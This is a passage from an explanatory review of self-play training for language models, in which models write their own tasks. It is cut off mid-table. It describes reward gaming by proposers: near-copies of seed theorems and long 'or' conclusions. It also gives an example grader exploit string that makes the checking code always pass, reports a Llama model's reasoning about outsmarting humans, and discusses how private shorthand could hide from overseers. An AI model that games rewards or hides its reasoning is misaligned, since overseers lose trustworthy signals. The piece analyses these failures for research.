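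3. The model acts as solver and attempts the task eight times, which gives an estimate of its difficulty.
4. The solver answers a batch of accepted tasks, and Python marks the answers.
5. The algorithm updates the model using the rewards from both roles. It compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type.

If p is the share of the eight attempts that succeed, the rewards are:

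- Proposer: 0 if p = 0 or p = 1, and 1 − p otherwise
- Solver: 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a badly formatted one

The proposer's reward uses the same formula as in *CompassPlay* and is highest for barely solvable puzzles, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

The checks in step 2 are easy to read and fairly loose. They forbid modules for random numbers, dates and starting other programs, among others, but the researchers still recommend running the code in a separate service for safety. Running each program twice catches only frequent randomness, so a program that gave an unusual result once in a hundred runs would pass about 98% of the time. None of the checks covers what the puzzle is about.

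A person can find out which answers earn the solver's reward by reading the program and a few lines of checking code, or by running them. Reading the code can also reveal mistakes before training begins. The published check for find-an-input tasks pastes the solver's answer into a line of Python that compares `f(answer)` with the target. If the target were 18, the answer `[]) or (True` would turn that line, taken literally, into `18 == f([]) or (True)`, which is always true. Zhao and colleagues report no such trick, and other parts of their software may block it.

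### What the training achieved

The researchers tested five main starting models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which used the puzzles the models had written. Qwen2.5 and Llama are families of openly available models, and "Coder" means a version with extra training on code.

| Starting model | Coding average, before and after | Mathematics average, before and after |
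|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The larger Coder models gained more, and mathematics improved more than coding even though every puzzle was about code. The 7-billion-parameter Coder model scored 50.4, the mean of its coding and mathematics averages. The previous best model of that size, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 curated problems.

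That comparison mixes two starting points, since Open-Reasoner-Zero began from the general Qwen model. Training on self-made tasks brought that model to only 46.8. With Llama, a method that used curated problems also scored slightly higher, at 20.5 against 19.2. But among the models that began from Qwen's Coder version, the best rival reached only 44.3. Self-made tasks thus worked nearly as well as curated ones in general, and clearly better when the model was already good at code.

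Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using the general 7-billion-parameter model. Its score fell from 46.8 to 43.3 when it trained only on predicting outputs. Removing the program-inference tasks lowered the score to 43.8, as did no longer showing the proposer earlier examples. Leaving the proposer untrained lowered it by only 1.4 points. The full system had gained 7 points over the model's 39.8 before training, so most of the gain came from solving varied puzzles and little from teaching the model to choose them well.

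The puzzles also contained information that was not part of the formal task. When the researchers deleted comments from the programs, performance dropped significantly. They suggest that the comments served as hints from the proposer to the solver, making some otherwise impossible puzzles solvable. Some programs also contained variables that gave away the answer. Removing them lowered performance too, so the researchers left them in the final system.

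A person reading the puzzles could find the hints and the leaked answers. But the software does not restrict the message that accompanies a program-inference task, so a private shorthand that helped the solver could earn the proposer as much reward as clear English. The solver's reasoning already departed from English at times, and one published example switches to Chinese partway through.

### The "uh-oh moment"

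At step 132 of training, while reasoning about what puzzle to write next, the Llama model described an absurdly convoluted function and wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this the "uh-oh moment" and reported several worrying passages from the same model. They acknowledged they had not worked out how to manage self-improving systems safely, and concluded that such training still needs oversight, even though it needs fewer people to write tasks.

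The prompt explains much of the passage. The proposer was told to write a difficult puzzle to give a "test subject" as an I.Q. test, and its reward was higher when the solver usually failed. A model told to stump somebody may well write about outsmarting people. Researchers would need to give the same prompt to the original Llama model and count similar passages at each stage of training to find out whether self-play had made such language more common. The paper does not report this comparison.

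The passage shows a gap in the training process. The proposer's reward depended on whether its program passed the checks and how often the solver succeeded, so nothing in the reward discouraged the reasoning that came before the program. One passage cannot establish that the model had a lasting goal of outsmarting people, or that it would act on such a goal outside a puzzle.

The researchers could notice the passage because it was in plain English. They would have learned much less from the finished puzzle, since a convoluted function may look the same whether the model wrote about outsmarting humans or about teaching recursion. If the reasoning had been a list of learned numbers, they could have examined only the puzzle.

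### When the solver votes on the answer

An interpreter can grade only tasks that people or models can express as programs. Other researchers wanted to use self-made tasks more widely, and *LongZero* (2026) traces how the approach spread to games and agents. R-Zero, an early successor, appeared in 2025. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes it as a proposer and a solver that improve together and create their own curriculum.

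R-Zero has no interpreter to supply the correct answer. According to *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), R-Zero samples several answers from the solver and treats the majority answer as correct. It trains on questions for which the solver's measured accuracy is neither very high nor very low. Agent0, a related system for models that use software tools, also relies on votes among answers.

Suppose the question is "What is the sum of all prime numbers below 20?" The correct answer is 77. If six of ten attempts wrongly count 1 as a prime and give 78, the reward goes to 78, although anyone who read only the question would expect it to go to 77.

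A person therefore has to read the solver's sampled answers as well as the question to know which answer is rewarded. The voting rule is simple, but its result can change as the solver learns, so the rewarded answer to the same question might be 78 early in training and 77 later. Votes that reinforce a shared mistake can also contribute to collapse, a breakdown of self-play in which tasks become degenerate or the solver's real ability falls.

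Chu and colleagues think majority voting takes little compute and is relatively hard to exploit, but is largely limited to questions with a definite answer. Ten attempts at a letter of condolence, for example, will probably produce ten different letters, with no majority.

### When the reward comes from the model's own predictions

For open-ended requests, a developer can use another model as a judge. Language Self-Play, another system from 2025, did this with a judge that stayed fixed throughout training. A fixed judge can limit progress, because the solver stops learning once the judge cannot tell its answers apart. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a solver can learn to exploit a judge's preference for particular formatting or longer answers. It replaces the judge with a score computed from the solver's own predictions.

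In G-Zero, the proposer writes a request and a short hint, both in English. The solver first answers without the hint. The software then measures how much the hint would change the probability of each token, or piece of text, in that answer:

δ = average of [log P(token without the hint) − log P(token with the hint)]

Each probability also depends on the request and the preceding tokens. If a token has a probability of 0.50 without the hint and 0.40 with it, it contributes log(0.50/0.40), or about 0.22. A high δ means the hint makes the solver's original answer much less likely. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated requests. For example, a 400-character hint reduces the reward by 0.06.

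The solver learns in a separate step. It answers the same request again with the hint available, and training teaches it to favour this second answer over the first even without the hint. The system trains only on pairs in the lower half of the δ scores, because very large shifts can make training unstable and may mean that the hint revealed the answer. In the first round with Qwen3-8B, the average δ for the remaining pairs was between 0.040 and 0.060, depending on the type of request. At those values, the hint typically lowered the probability of each token by around 5%.

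The formula measures how much a hint changes the answer, and a false hint can change it as much as a true one. If a request asks for the capital of Australia and the hint says "Sydney", the solver may abandon a correct answer, and training could then reinforce the error. Filters for length and repetition would not necessarily remove the error. Huang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the system, the solver eventually comes close to the best possible policy, but only if requests are varied and answers given with hints are usually better than those given without.

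A person who reads the request, the hint and both answers cannot tell what reward the proposer will get, because it depends on token probabilities from a network with 8 billion parameters. Someone with a copy of the solver could calculate δ for one hint, but would have no general rule for which hints score highest. The scores also change whenever the solver does. Huang and colleagues found that δ scores were generally higher in the second round, which they attribute to the proposer writing more complex hints for a stronger solver.

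G-Zero's gains were modest. Over two rounds, the average score across chat, instruction-following and mathematics tests rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for a Qwen model and from 42.77 to 43.90 for a Llama model. The Qwen model improved at mathematics even though over 70% of the first-round training pairs were advice, writing or other open-ended requests. In the same tests, R-Zero scored below the original models, at 32.59 for Qwen and 40.89 for Llama. However, Chu and colleagues tested the same Qwen model on different benchmarks and found R-Zero slightly ahead of G-Zero on both checkable and open-ended tasks, so it is uncertain which method is better.

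### When the judge trains alongside the solver

J-Zero, by Chu and colleagues, again uses a judge but keeps training it. The judge is a neural network with 8 billion parameters that scores an answer to a given request. The solver's reward is this score, converted to a value between 0 and 1. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver's answers score badly, with a penalty for repetitive requests.

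The judge needs examples of better and worse answers, and labelling them with its own scores could reinforce its biases. Chu and colleagues instead chose pairs in which they expected one answer to be better because of how the system had produced it:

- The solver's answer should beat the proposer's answer to the same request, because only the solver trains to answer well.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat one that the solver writes in a single attempt.

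Training then raises the judge's score for the expected winner relative to the loser. If the expected winner's score is higher by d, the loss is log(1 + e^−d), which is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when d is 2.

These labels were often wrong at first. In an independent comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the assembled answer in only 21.1% of first-round pairs that were not ties. This share stayed below half for three rounds and later rose to between 70% and 80%. The solver's answer beat the proposer's in 87.9% of pairs at first and about 66% later. A person who knew the labelling rule would still not have known how often the judge was trained on a wrong label.

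The requests in J-Zero are in plain English, but the success condition is the judge network. If the request is "Write a short apology to a customer whose parcel is late," a reader can say what a good apology would contain, but can't tell from the request whether the judge will score an answer higher for adding a second paragraph, offering a discount or using a more formal tone. The only practical way to find out is to run the judge on many answers, which leaves the same uncertainty about untested answers as a learned vector does.

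The performance gains give developers a reason to accept this. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, J-Zero raised the average score on tasks with checkable answers from 44.9 to 54.4, and on open-ended tasks from 9.6 to 20.8. It was still improving after ten rounds, whereas R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two. J-Zero had an initial advantage because its judge was a reward model trained elsewhere. Models also score open-ended tests such as AlpacaEval, so some of the gain there may reflect biases that those models share with J-Zero's judge. Shared biases could not explain the improvement on mathematics problems with definite answers.

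A frozen judge produced much of the same improvement, with scores of 52.7 on checkable tasks and 16.4 on open-ended ones. It kept pace with the co-trained judge for about three rounds before progress levelled off. Researchers can study a frozen judge once and use what they learn for the rest of training, but a co-trained judge changes in every round. If they found that the judge favoured long apologies in the first round, they would have to test it again in the tenth before assuming it still did.

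## Why training on self-made tasks breaks down

Self-play often works for a few rounds and then stalls or loses what it had gained, as R-Zero and G-Zero did. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems whose proposers drifted towards trivial or unsolvable tasks. Two studies from 2026 looked for the causes in controlled experiments. In *Survive or Collapse*, a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara and Cisco Research let broken tasks into the training pool, and accuracy fell to almost zero. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, a team at Stanford University ran self-play for much longer than earlier researchers had and found that a proposer can fill the pool with valid tasks that don't help the solver.

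### Seven training runs with and without a gate

The Santa Barbara team gave both roles to one Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The proposer wrote a Python function and an input, and the solver had to predict the output, as in one of Absolute Zero's three puzzle types. The researchers varied three parts of the loop:

- The gate. When it is on, a program must run without an error and give the same output twice, as in Absolute Zero. When it is off, any response that the software can parse enters the pool.
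- The solver's reward. The solver earns 1 for matching the interpreter's output or, in the self-consistency version, a reward that depends only on how many of its attempts agree.
- The proposer's reward. This is 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight fresh attempts. The software judges those attempts against either the interpreter's output or the output that the proposer claimed.

If the software grades the solver against the proposer's claimed output, the proposer can earn the full reward by claiming a wrong output for an easy program, because the software then counts the solver's correct answers as failures.

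The team repeated the runs in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. An expression might multiply x + 2 by y, which gives 20 when x is 3 and y is 4. The model had not seen the language before, and every valid expression has exactly one answer, so these runs rule out explanations that apply only to Python.

| Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Gate | Python accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
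|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| Interpreter | Correct output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Interpreter | Correct output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | Correct output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

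In Python, every run with the gate learned, while every run without it fell below 1% accuracy. Most surprisingly, accuracy rose to 0.67 in the third run, although neither role's reward ever used the true output. In the fourth run, the model collapsed even though both rewards used the true output. The models split the same way on finding inputs and writing code, which they had not practised.

The results in the small language are less clear-cut. The team tested each run on 150 expressions, so chance could shift a score by about four points. The gains with the gate are only a little larger than that, and the two ungated runs that rewarded correct outputs scored about the same as the starting model. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large to be chance. So in a language where every expression has one answer, only the agreement reward led to collapse.

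### Two routes to collapse

Some Python programs have no single correct output. A function that turns a set of words into a list may return the words in a different order each time Python starts. If the recorded output is `['red', 'blue']`, a solver that answers `['blue', 'red']` gets no reward, even though it followed the program just as well. Without the gate, the pool filled with programs like this, including some whose output depended on how Python displays decimals. Matching the recorded output was then a very weak signal of correct reasoning.

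The self-consistency reward fails in a different way. It is k/n, where n is the number of attempts at a task, 16 in these runs, and k is the number that gave the same answer, counting the attempt itself. Take the earlier program that adds up the even numbers in a list and multiplies the total by the length of the list. For [1, 2, 4] the correct output is 18, but a solver that multiplies by the number of even entries gets 12. A group of 16 attempts might look like this:

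| Answer | Attempts | Self-consistency reward | Reward for the correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 10/16 = 0.63 | 0 |
| 18 | 4 | 4/16 = 0.25 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1/16 = 0.06 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1/16 = 0.06 | 0 |

The average self-consistency reward is 0.46. Only the wrong answer, 12, scores above that average, so training makes 12 more likely and 18 less likely. Once all 16 attempts give 12, they all receive the same reward, so it can no longer correct the mistake.

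The Santa Barbara team measured how far the solver's average agreement reward exceeded its true accuracy. In the ungated Python runs with the agreement reward, this gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, which means the solver agreed with itself on nearly every task and was nearly always wrong. Once the solver had settled on a shared answer in these runs, broken tasks earned higher rewards than sound ones, because agreement is easiest when nothing in the task determines what the answer should be.

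*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) mathematically analyzes a model that trains on a fixed set of problems, with no proposer. If the model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, that answer's expected agreement reward is also pᵢ, and the average reward over all answers is the sum of the squared probabilities. Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the first answer is 0.12 above average and the other two are below. The most likely answer always earns at least the average reward, because a weighted average of the probabilities cannot exceed the largest one.

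A term that evens out the probabilities can keep the model from settling on one answer if it is strong enough. For ten possible answers and groups of 16, Hwang and Hwang calculate that the model always settles on one answer when the term's strength is below about 0.09, and always keeps its probability spread across answers when it is above about 0.24. Between those values, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. But they also prove that a term that treats all answers alike doesn't change which answers are more likely than others, so it can keep a correct answer among the samples without ever making it the most likely one. When they tested a bonus for rare answers on a set of mathematics problems, it kept more correct answers among the samples but lowered accuracy on a single attempt.

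Their problems were well formed, so a gate like the one in *Survive or Collapse* would have admitted all of them, and the agreement reward still pushed the model towards the answers it already preferred. One likely reason accuracy rose in the gated runs with that reward is that correct attempts give the same output, while mistaken attempts tend to give different ones. If four of 16 attempts give the right output and the other 12 all make different errors, the right output earns 0.25 and each error earns 0.06, so the reward favours the right output even at 25% accuracy. A program with no definite output has no right answer for the attempts to converge on. If this is the explanation, the gate would give much less protection on tasks where most attempts make the same mistake, like the one in the table.

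### When cleaner tasks made things worse

With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the model collapsed sooner when the software scored the proposer against the interpreter's output than when it used the proposer's own claims. The Santa Barbara team call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox" because one would expect access to the truth to help.

The team's explanation is that a proposer scored against real outputs concentrates on tidy, well-structured programs. The solver can settle on a shared answer to such programs more quickly, and its reward doesn't depend on whether that answer is right. This fits the Python results, but the team did not test it, for example by giving the solver fixed proportions of tidy and untidy programs. The paradox also concerns only how quickly the runs failed. Both ended near zero in Python, and in the small language the run with the better-informed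 proposer finished higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18.

This is the closest either study comes to a case where more readable tasks did harm. A person could presumably follow the clean programs more easily than the messy ones and say what each should output. But the solver's reward did not depend on that output, so someone who read the tasks and judged them sound would have had no warning of the collapse.

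### How much leakage a gate can tolerate

Real filters make mistakes, so the team also tried gates that let some failing programs through. The leak rate is the share of failing programs that the gate admits. If 400 of 1,000 proposals fail the check, a 5% leak rate admits 20 of them. In these runs, the solver received the self-consistency reward, and the proposer's reward used the proposer's own claims as the reference.

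The damage showed up in the training data at a far lower leak rate than in the test scores. With no leak, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks was 0.16 late in training. At a 5% leak rate, the gap was 0.44, but accuracy on held-out Python tasks had barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, but only 0.004 at 40%.

A broader test would have hidden the failure until the leak rate was higher. The team also averaged scores over several kinds of coding task, some easier than the one the model was practising. At a 40% leak rate, the model had almost completely lost the skill it was training, but this average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. The average fell below its starting value only at a 70% leak rate.

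Noisy marking does less damage when the tasks are fixed. According to earlier theory that the team cites, training on fixed tasks should keep working as long as sound tasks are more likely than broken ones to pass the check. This condition holds here at every leak rate below 100%. But in self-play, a broken task in the pool also influences what the proposer writes next, so errors can compound.

The researchers also tested whether a leak is safer once a model has become stable. They trained with a strict gate for 150 steps, then allowed 5% leakage. Scores matched those of the strict run until step 400, but by step 450 accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 under the strict gate. By step 500 it had partly recovered, to 0.481 against 0.686. A 5% leak did little harm when present from the start, and it is unclear why it did so much more when introduced late. The researchers made only one such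 comparison, so the difference could be due to timing or to ordinary variation between runs.

Even a perfect gate did not keep the model improving. In the run where both rewards used the interpreter's output, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was still supplying new problems. It then improved more slowly by practising on stored problems, and stopped improving at about step 440. By the end of the strict-gate version of the leak experiment, fewer than 1% of proposals were entering the pool. Loosening the gate did not help, because few tasks were suitably difficult for the solver anyway. The team suggest adding outside tasks from time to time.

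### Thousands of valid theorems that did not help

The Stanford team wanted to know how far self-play could go with a fixed set of hard problems and a lot of computing power. They used Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. From a large public collection they removed problems that existing models solved easily and problems that looked impossible, which left 3,323. They then gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs, three roles, with a separate copy for each:

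1. For each problem the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a related theorem that should be easier and should help with the original.
2. The solver attempts every original problem and every new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores how relevant and how clearly stated each new theorem is. The Guide does not train.
4. The algorithm updates the solver on its correct proofs of problems it solved in at most half of its attempts, and updates the proposer using the product R_solve × R_guide.

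R_solve is 0 if the solver never proves the theorem, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. Otherwise it is 1 minus the solver's success rate. R_guide combines three ratings:

R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance is scored from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the theorem's conclusion is scored from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem includes assumptions that the proof does not need. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is 0. In all the examples below, the solver proves the theorem in two of eight attempts, so R_solve is 0.75. The software later rescales the rewards within each batch without changing their order.

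| New theorem | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | R_guide | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and simply stated | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Helpful, with an unneeded assumption | 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 4.50 |
| Unrelated but simply stated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3.00 |
| Helpful but convoluted | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under this formula, a tidy theorem unrelated to the target still scores more than half as much as a helpful one, and a convoluted theorem scores zero no matter how helpful it is.

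### What the Guide added

The team first tuned three ordinary reinforcement-learning methods on the same 3,323 problems and chose the best as the baseline. They measured progress by the share of problems that the solver had proved at least once during training, and fitted a curve to estimate each method's ceiling, the share at which it would level off. Self-play with the Guide had an estimated ceiling 7% higher than the baseline's, and it passed the baseline's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. It eventually proved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that the baseline never solved.

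After 6.3 million generated attempts, the small model had also proved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. That is about 1,900 attempts per target problem, although some went to self-made theorems. Long training on a fixed set of problems can therefore make up for a model's small size on those problems, but the small model may not be the better prover in general, because it had trained on the problems used for the comparison.

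To find out which parts of the method mattered, the team removed them:

- Without the Guide's score, self-play still beat the baseline clearly. Its estimated ceiling was 65.5%, compared with 67.1% for the full method.
- With a proposer that never trained, it did worse than that but still better than the baseline. The solver soon learned most of what such a proposer could write.
- With neither the Guide nor a target problem in the proposer's prompt, it did no better than the baseline, even though the proposer wrote plenty of difficult theorems.

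The run without the Guide shows how a proposer can game its reward. After about 4 million attempts, the proposer began writing many more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove. Over 80% of its theorems had a disjunctive conclusion (several alternatives joined by "or"), compared with under 10% of the original problems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Although the solver had more material to train on, it made slower progress on the problems that mattered.

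The Stanford paper does not analyse why the proposer used "or", but a possible reason is that proving "A or B or C" requires proving only one of the three. A proposer can combine one provable statement with several false or very hard ones, so that the solver has to search for the provable one. This can produce a theorem that the solver proves in only one or two of eight attempts, which earns close to the highest possible R_solve even though the solver practises only that search.

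The Guide stopped this drift, and theorems in the full method stayed close to the originals in length and form. It had a much smaller effect on the number of problems solved. The two estimated ceilings differ by 1.6 percentage points, and the team advise caution about differences below 1.1. They also report that the full method was ahead throughout training, which makes the small advantage more believable. Still, showing the proposer an unsolved problem seems to have mattered more than scoring what it wrote.

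The solver can also stall the loop. When the team trained it with CISPO, another common reinforcement-learning method, its answers quickly became almost identical across attempts. It then proved most theorems in either all eight attempts or none. Both outcomes give the proposer no reward, so the proposer also could not learn. The estimated ceiling was about the same as with CISPO alone.

### Near-copies and other ways to game the proposer's reward

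*CompassPlay* uses the same 3,323 theorems with a different reward and led to a different kind of gaming. Its premise is that the solver can learn different things from two equally difficult tasks. For each new theorem, the software calculates the direction in which training on its proof would shift the solver's parameters. It does the same for a seed theorem the solver has already proved, then rewards the proposer according to how closely the two directions match.

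Copying the seed theorem is the easiest way to match its direction. By iteration 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for this reward were near-copies of their seeds, and many differed only in their variable names. The rate had fallen below 1% by iteration 40 with an ordinary difficulty reward. The researchers discouraged copying by multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct words and symbols that the two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. A near-copy with a match of 0.95 and a J of 0.9 receives 0.095, while a fresh theorem with a match of 0.4 and a J of 0.3 receives 0.28.

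With this correction, the method proved as many theorems as training with the difficulty reward did in 150 iterations, while using 40% less computing time. In the coding experiments, where the proposer never saw the reference problems and so could not copy them, the method beat Absolute Zero's reward by 1.5 points on coding tests and 2.7 on mathematics, averaged over three runs. These results support the Stanford team's view that the solver's success rate is a poor guide to a task's value. They do not directly replicate the team's result, because the proposer built on theorems the solver had already proved instead of unsolved ones, and the researchers ran each Lean method only once.

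In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) treat theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. They prove that if the network is well connected, a proposer that follows links at random is enough to make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. To counter the drift towards artificially complex theorems, they suggest choosing theorems that make the training set more diverse, which the software estimates from how closely neighbouring theorems are connected. If this works in practice, convoluted theorems may result from the proposer staying in one area of mathematics, and a measure of diversity might do the Guide's job without scoring theorems for clarity.

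### Running out of things to learn

In a position paper, Liu, Qi and colleagues argue more generally that self-play stalls when new rounds of tasks stop adding learnable information, meaning patterns that a model of a given size can pick up and reuse. Neither a thousand copies of one sentence nor a thousand random numbers contain much of it, because the copies add almost nothing new and the random numbers have no pattern. Useful tasks lie between these extremes, at a point that depends on the model.

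Their measure, epiplexity, estimates how much learnable information the tasks contain. To calculate it, they train a model on the tasks and add up how much worse it predicted each piece of text on first seeing it than after training. The team ran Absolute Zero's method on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters for nine rounds. On tasks where the solver had to find an input, its average reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94. The epiplexity of those tasks was 49,000 bits in the first round and 183,000 in the eighth, but it fell back to 49,000 in the ninth, so rising rewards did not mean that the tasks contained more to learn.

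These estimates may reflect the measuring method as much as the tasks. For tasks where the solver had to infer a program, every estimate was either about 76,000 bits or between 459,000 and 474,000. The method reports the value at a single checkpoint from training, so a small change in which checkpoint it picks could produce a jump of this kind. Liu and colleagues note that the measure is new, has not been widely validated, and cannot replace tests of accuracy.

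They recommend three changes: feeding the solver's improvements back into the proposer and verifier, letting the model or its reasoning time grow as training continues, and having the proposer seek out new material such as documents. The third recommendation fits the Santa Barbara results well, since the proposer in the gated runs ended up producing almost nothing new. It also fits the Stanford results, where the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning when it had a supply of unsolved problems from outside the loop, but only matched it otherwise.

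### Mechanical checks compared with readable tasks

The gate in *Survive or Collapse* checks that a program runs and gives the same output twice, which guarantees that each task has a definite answer. It would work equally well on programs that no person could follow. This is evidence that people don't have to understand the tasks for training to remain stable.

Every Lean run had much the same guarantee built in. A theorem counts as solved only if Lean accepts the proof, so false or badly formed theorems earn nothing for either role. The run without the Guide can therefore serve as a test of a strict mechanical check used alone. The solver did not collapse, and it did better than it would have with no self-made tasks. The theorems still deteriorated, because the check did not test whether they were worth proving.

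Mechanical checks also vary in strictness. In *PhysEvolve* (2026), a study of self-play on physics problems, a simple version of the method gave partial credit for answers close to the true value. When the solver had to predict what would happen next, it earned an average reward of 0.373 over 100 rounds without giving a single exactly correct answer. On two other types of task, it earned average rewards of 0.664 and 0.787, with fewer than 7% of answers exactly right. The solver had learned stock replies, such as an initial velocity of zero, that scored well across many problems. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank the available checks from formal verifiers down to a model's opinion of its own work. They observe that the strongest evidence of self-improvement comes from systems with the strictest checks.

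The Stanford study gives more support to the idea that clear tasks help, but it cannot show how much of the benefit comes from clarity. The Guide scores relevance and clarity together, and the team did not run a version that scored only one. The 1.6-point difference could come from keeping theorems relevant, keeping them simple, or both.

The Guide's standard of clarity also differs from legibility in the sense of being able to predict what will earn a reward. Anyone who knows Lean can tell that a theorem with twelve alternatives requires a proof that Lean accepts. It is harder to see what the theorem is for and which alternative is provable. The scores came from a 7-billion-parameter model, and nobody measured whether people found the high-scoring theorems easier to follow, so the study shows only that a model's simplicity scores kept the proposer from drifting.

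The Stanford team did read some of the tasks in order to write the rubric. They did a long trial run, looked through the theorems that the proposer produced, identified their faults and told the Guide to penalize them. They could do this because the theorems were in a notation they understood. A short script can count the long chains of "or", and the team's own graphs of the problem plot such counts, but someone had to read some theorems first to know that the chains were worth counting. If the proposer had written its tasks as learned vectors, the team could still have seen that extra training material was not helping, but finding out why would have been much harder.

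A written rubric can also make a model a better judge. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou et al., 2026) tested nine models on 150 pairs of answers chosen so that length, formatting or tone might mislead a judge. All nine did better with a rubric, and DeepSeek-V3.2 went from choosing the better answer 36% of the time to 75%. The test used a fixed set of answers, so it does not show how well a rubric would work when a proposer or solver trains against it for thousands of steps.

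The Stanford team expect that a fixed Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of theorem that helps will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide on which theorems led to a breakthrough. This Guide might recognise useful theorems that the rubric would have rejected, such as a disjunction that happens to be the key step. But the written rubric would no longer describe what the Guide favoured, so people would have to keep testing the Guide to find out, as with J-Zero's co-trained judge.

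## Self-play from the first step of pretraining

The language models that wrote their own puzzles and theorems had all been pretrained on human text first. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and most of what a language model knows comes from this stage. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, also removed the human text. They started with two small networks with random parameters, and one network produced all the training data for the other. They then tested the second network on English, photographs, recorded speech, melodies and DNA.

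### Two untrained networks and a very small language

The generator writes short programs, and the learner trains on their output without ever seeing the programs. The output is a string of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), and the learner has to predict each byte from the ones before it.

The programs are in a variant of Brainfuck, a language that has only eight instructions but can in principle express any computation. A program works on a row of cells that each hold one byte. Two instructions move along the row, two add or subtract 1, two mark the start and end of a loop, one reads a byte and one prints a byte. The reading instruction returns a random byte, so one program can produce many different outputs. Cowsik and colleagues added ten shorthand instructions for common patterns.

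Here is one of the programs that the generator wrote:

```
+[.++]
```

The first `+` changes the cell from 0 to 1. The brackets repeat the code between them while the cell is not 0. Each pass prints the cell and adds 2, so the output is 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. After 255 the cell wraps round to 1. It is always odd, so it never reaches 0, and the loop continues until the software stops it.

Every string of instructions is a working program. The software ignores unmatched brackets, joins the two ends of the row so that no program can run off it, and cuts off programs that take too long. The loop therefore needs no gate to remove broken tasks, and the next byte in the output serves as the answer key. Each round has four steps:

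1. The generator writes a batch of new programs. The software adds old programs and slightly altered copies of ones that earned high rewards.
2. The software runs them all.
3. The learner takes one training step on the outputs.
4. The generator trains to make highly rewarded programs more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from purely random programs.

### Why difficulty failed as a reward

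The team first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that were hard to predict, as other self-play systems do. But a program's output can be hard to predict without containing anything to learn. For example, `+[,.]` reads and prints random bytes until it draws a 0. Researchers measure prediction error in bits, and a blind guess among 256 values has an error of 8 bits per byte, which training cannot lower when the bytes are random. Rewarding medium difficulty would not solve the problem either, since the output of a program that alternates random bytes with zeros has an average error of 4 bits per byte and still contains almost nothing to learn.

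The reward they chose depends on how the learner has been changing:

r = | ⟨g, P ⊙ (θ_past − θ_now)⟩ |

Here θ_now is the list of the learner's current parameters, and θ_past is the same list from halfway through the run so far (in round 1,000, the list from round 500). The gradient g gives, for each parameter, how much the learner's error on the program's output would rise if that parameter increased slightly. P contains a weight for each parameter. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the angle brackets multiply matching entries and add up the results.

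Training reduces error by moving the parameters against the gradient. If g points from the learner's current parameters back towards its earlier ones, training on this program would move the parameters further in the direction they have already been moving.

Take a learner with only two parameters, which were (1.0, 0.5) in round 500 and are (0.4, 0.4) in round 1,000. Then θ_past − θ_now is (0.6, 0.1). With both weights in P set to 1, five programs might score as follows:

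| What the output would do | Gradient | Inner product | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend what the learner has been learning | (2, 0) | 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.2 | 1.2 |
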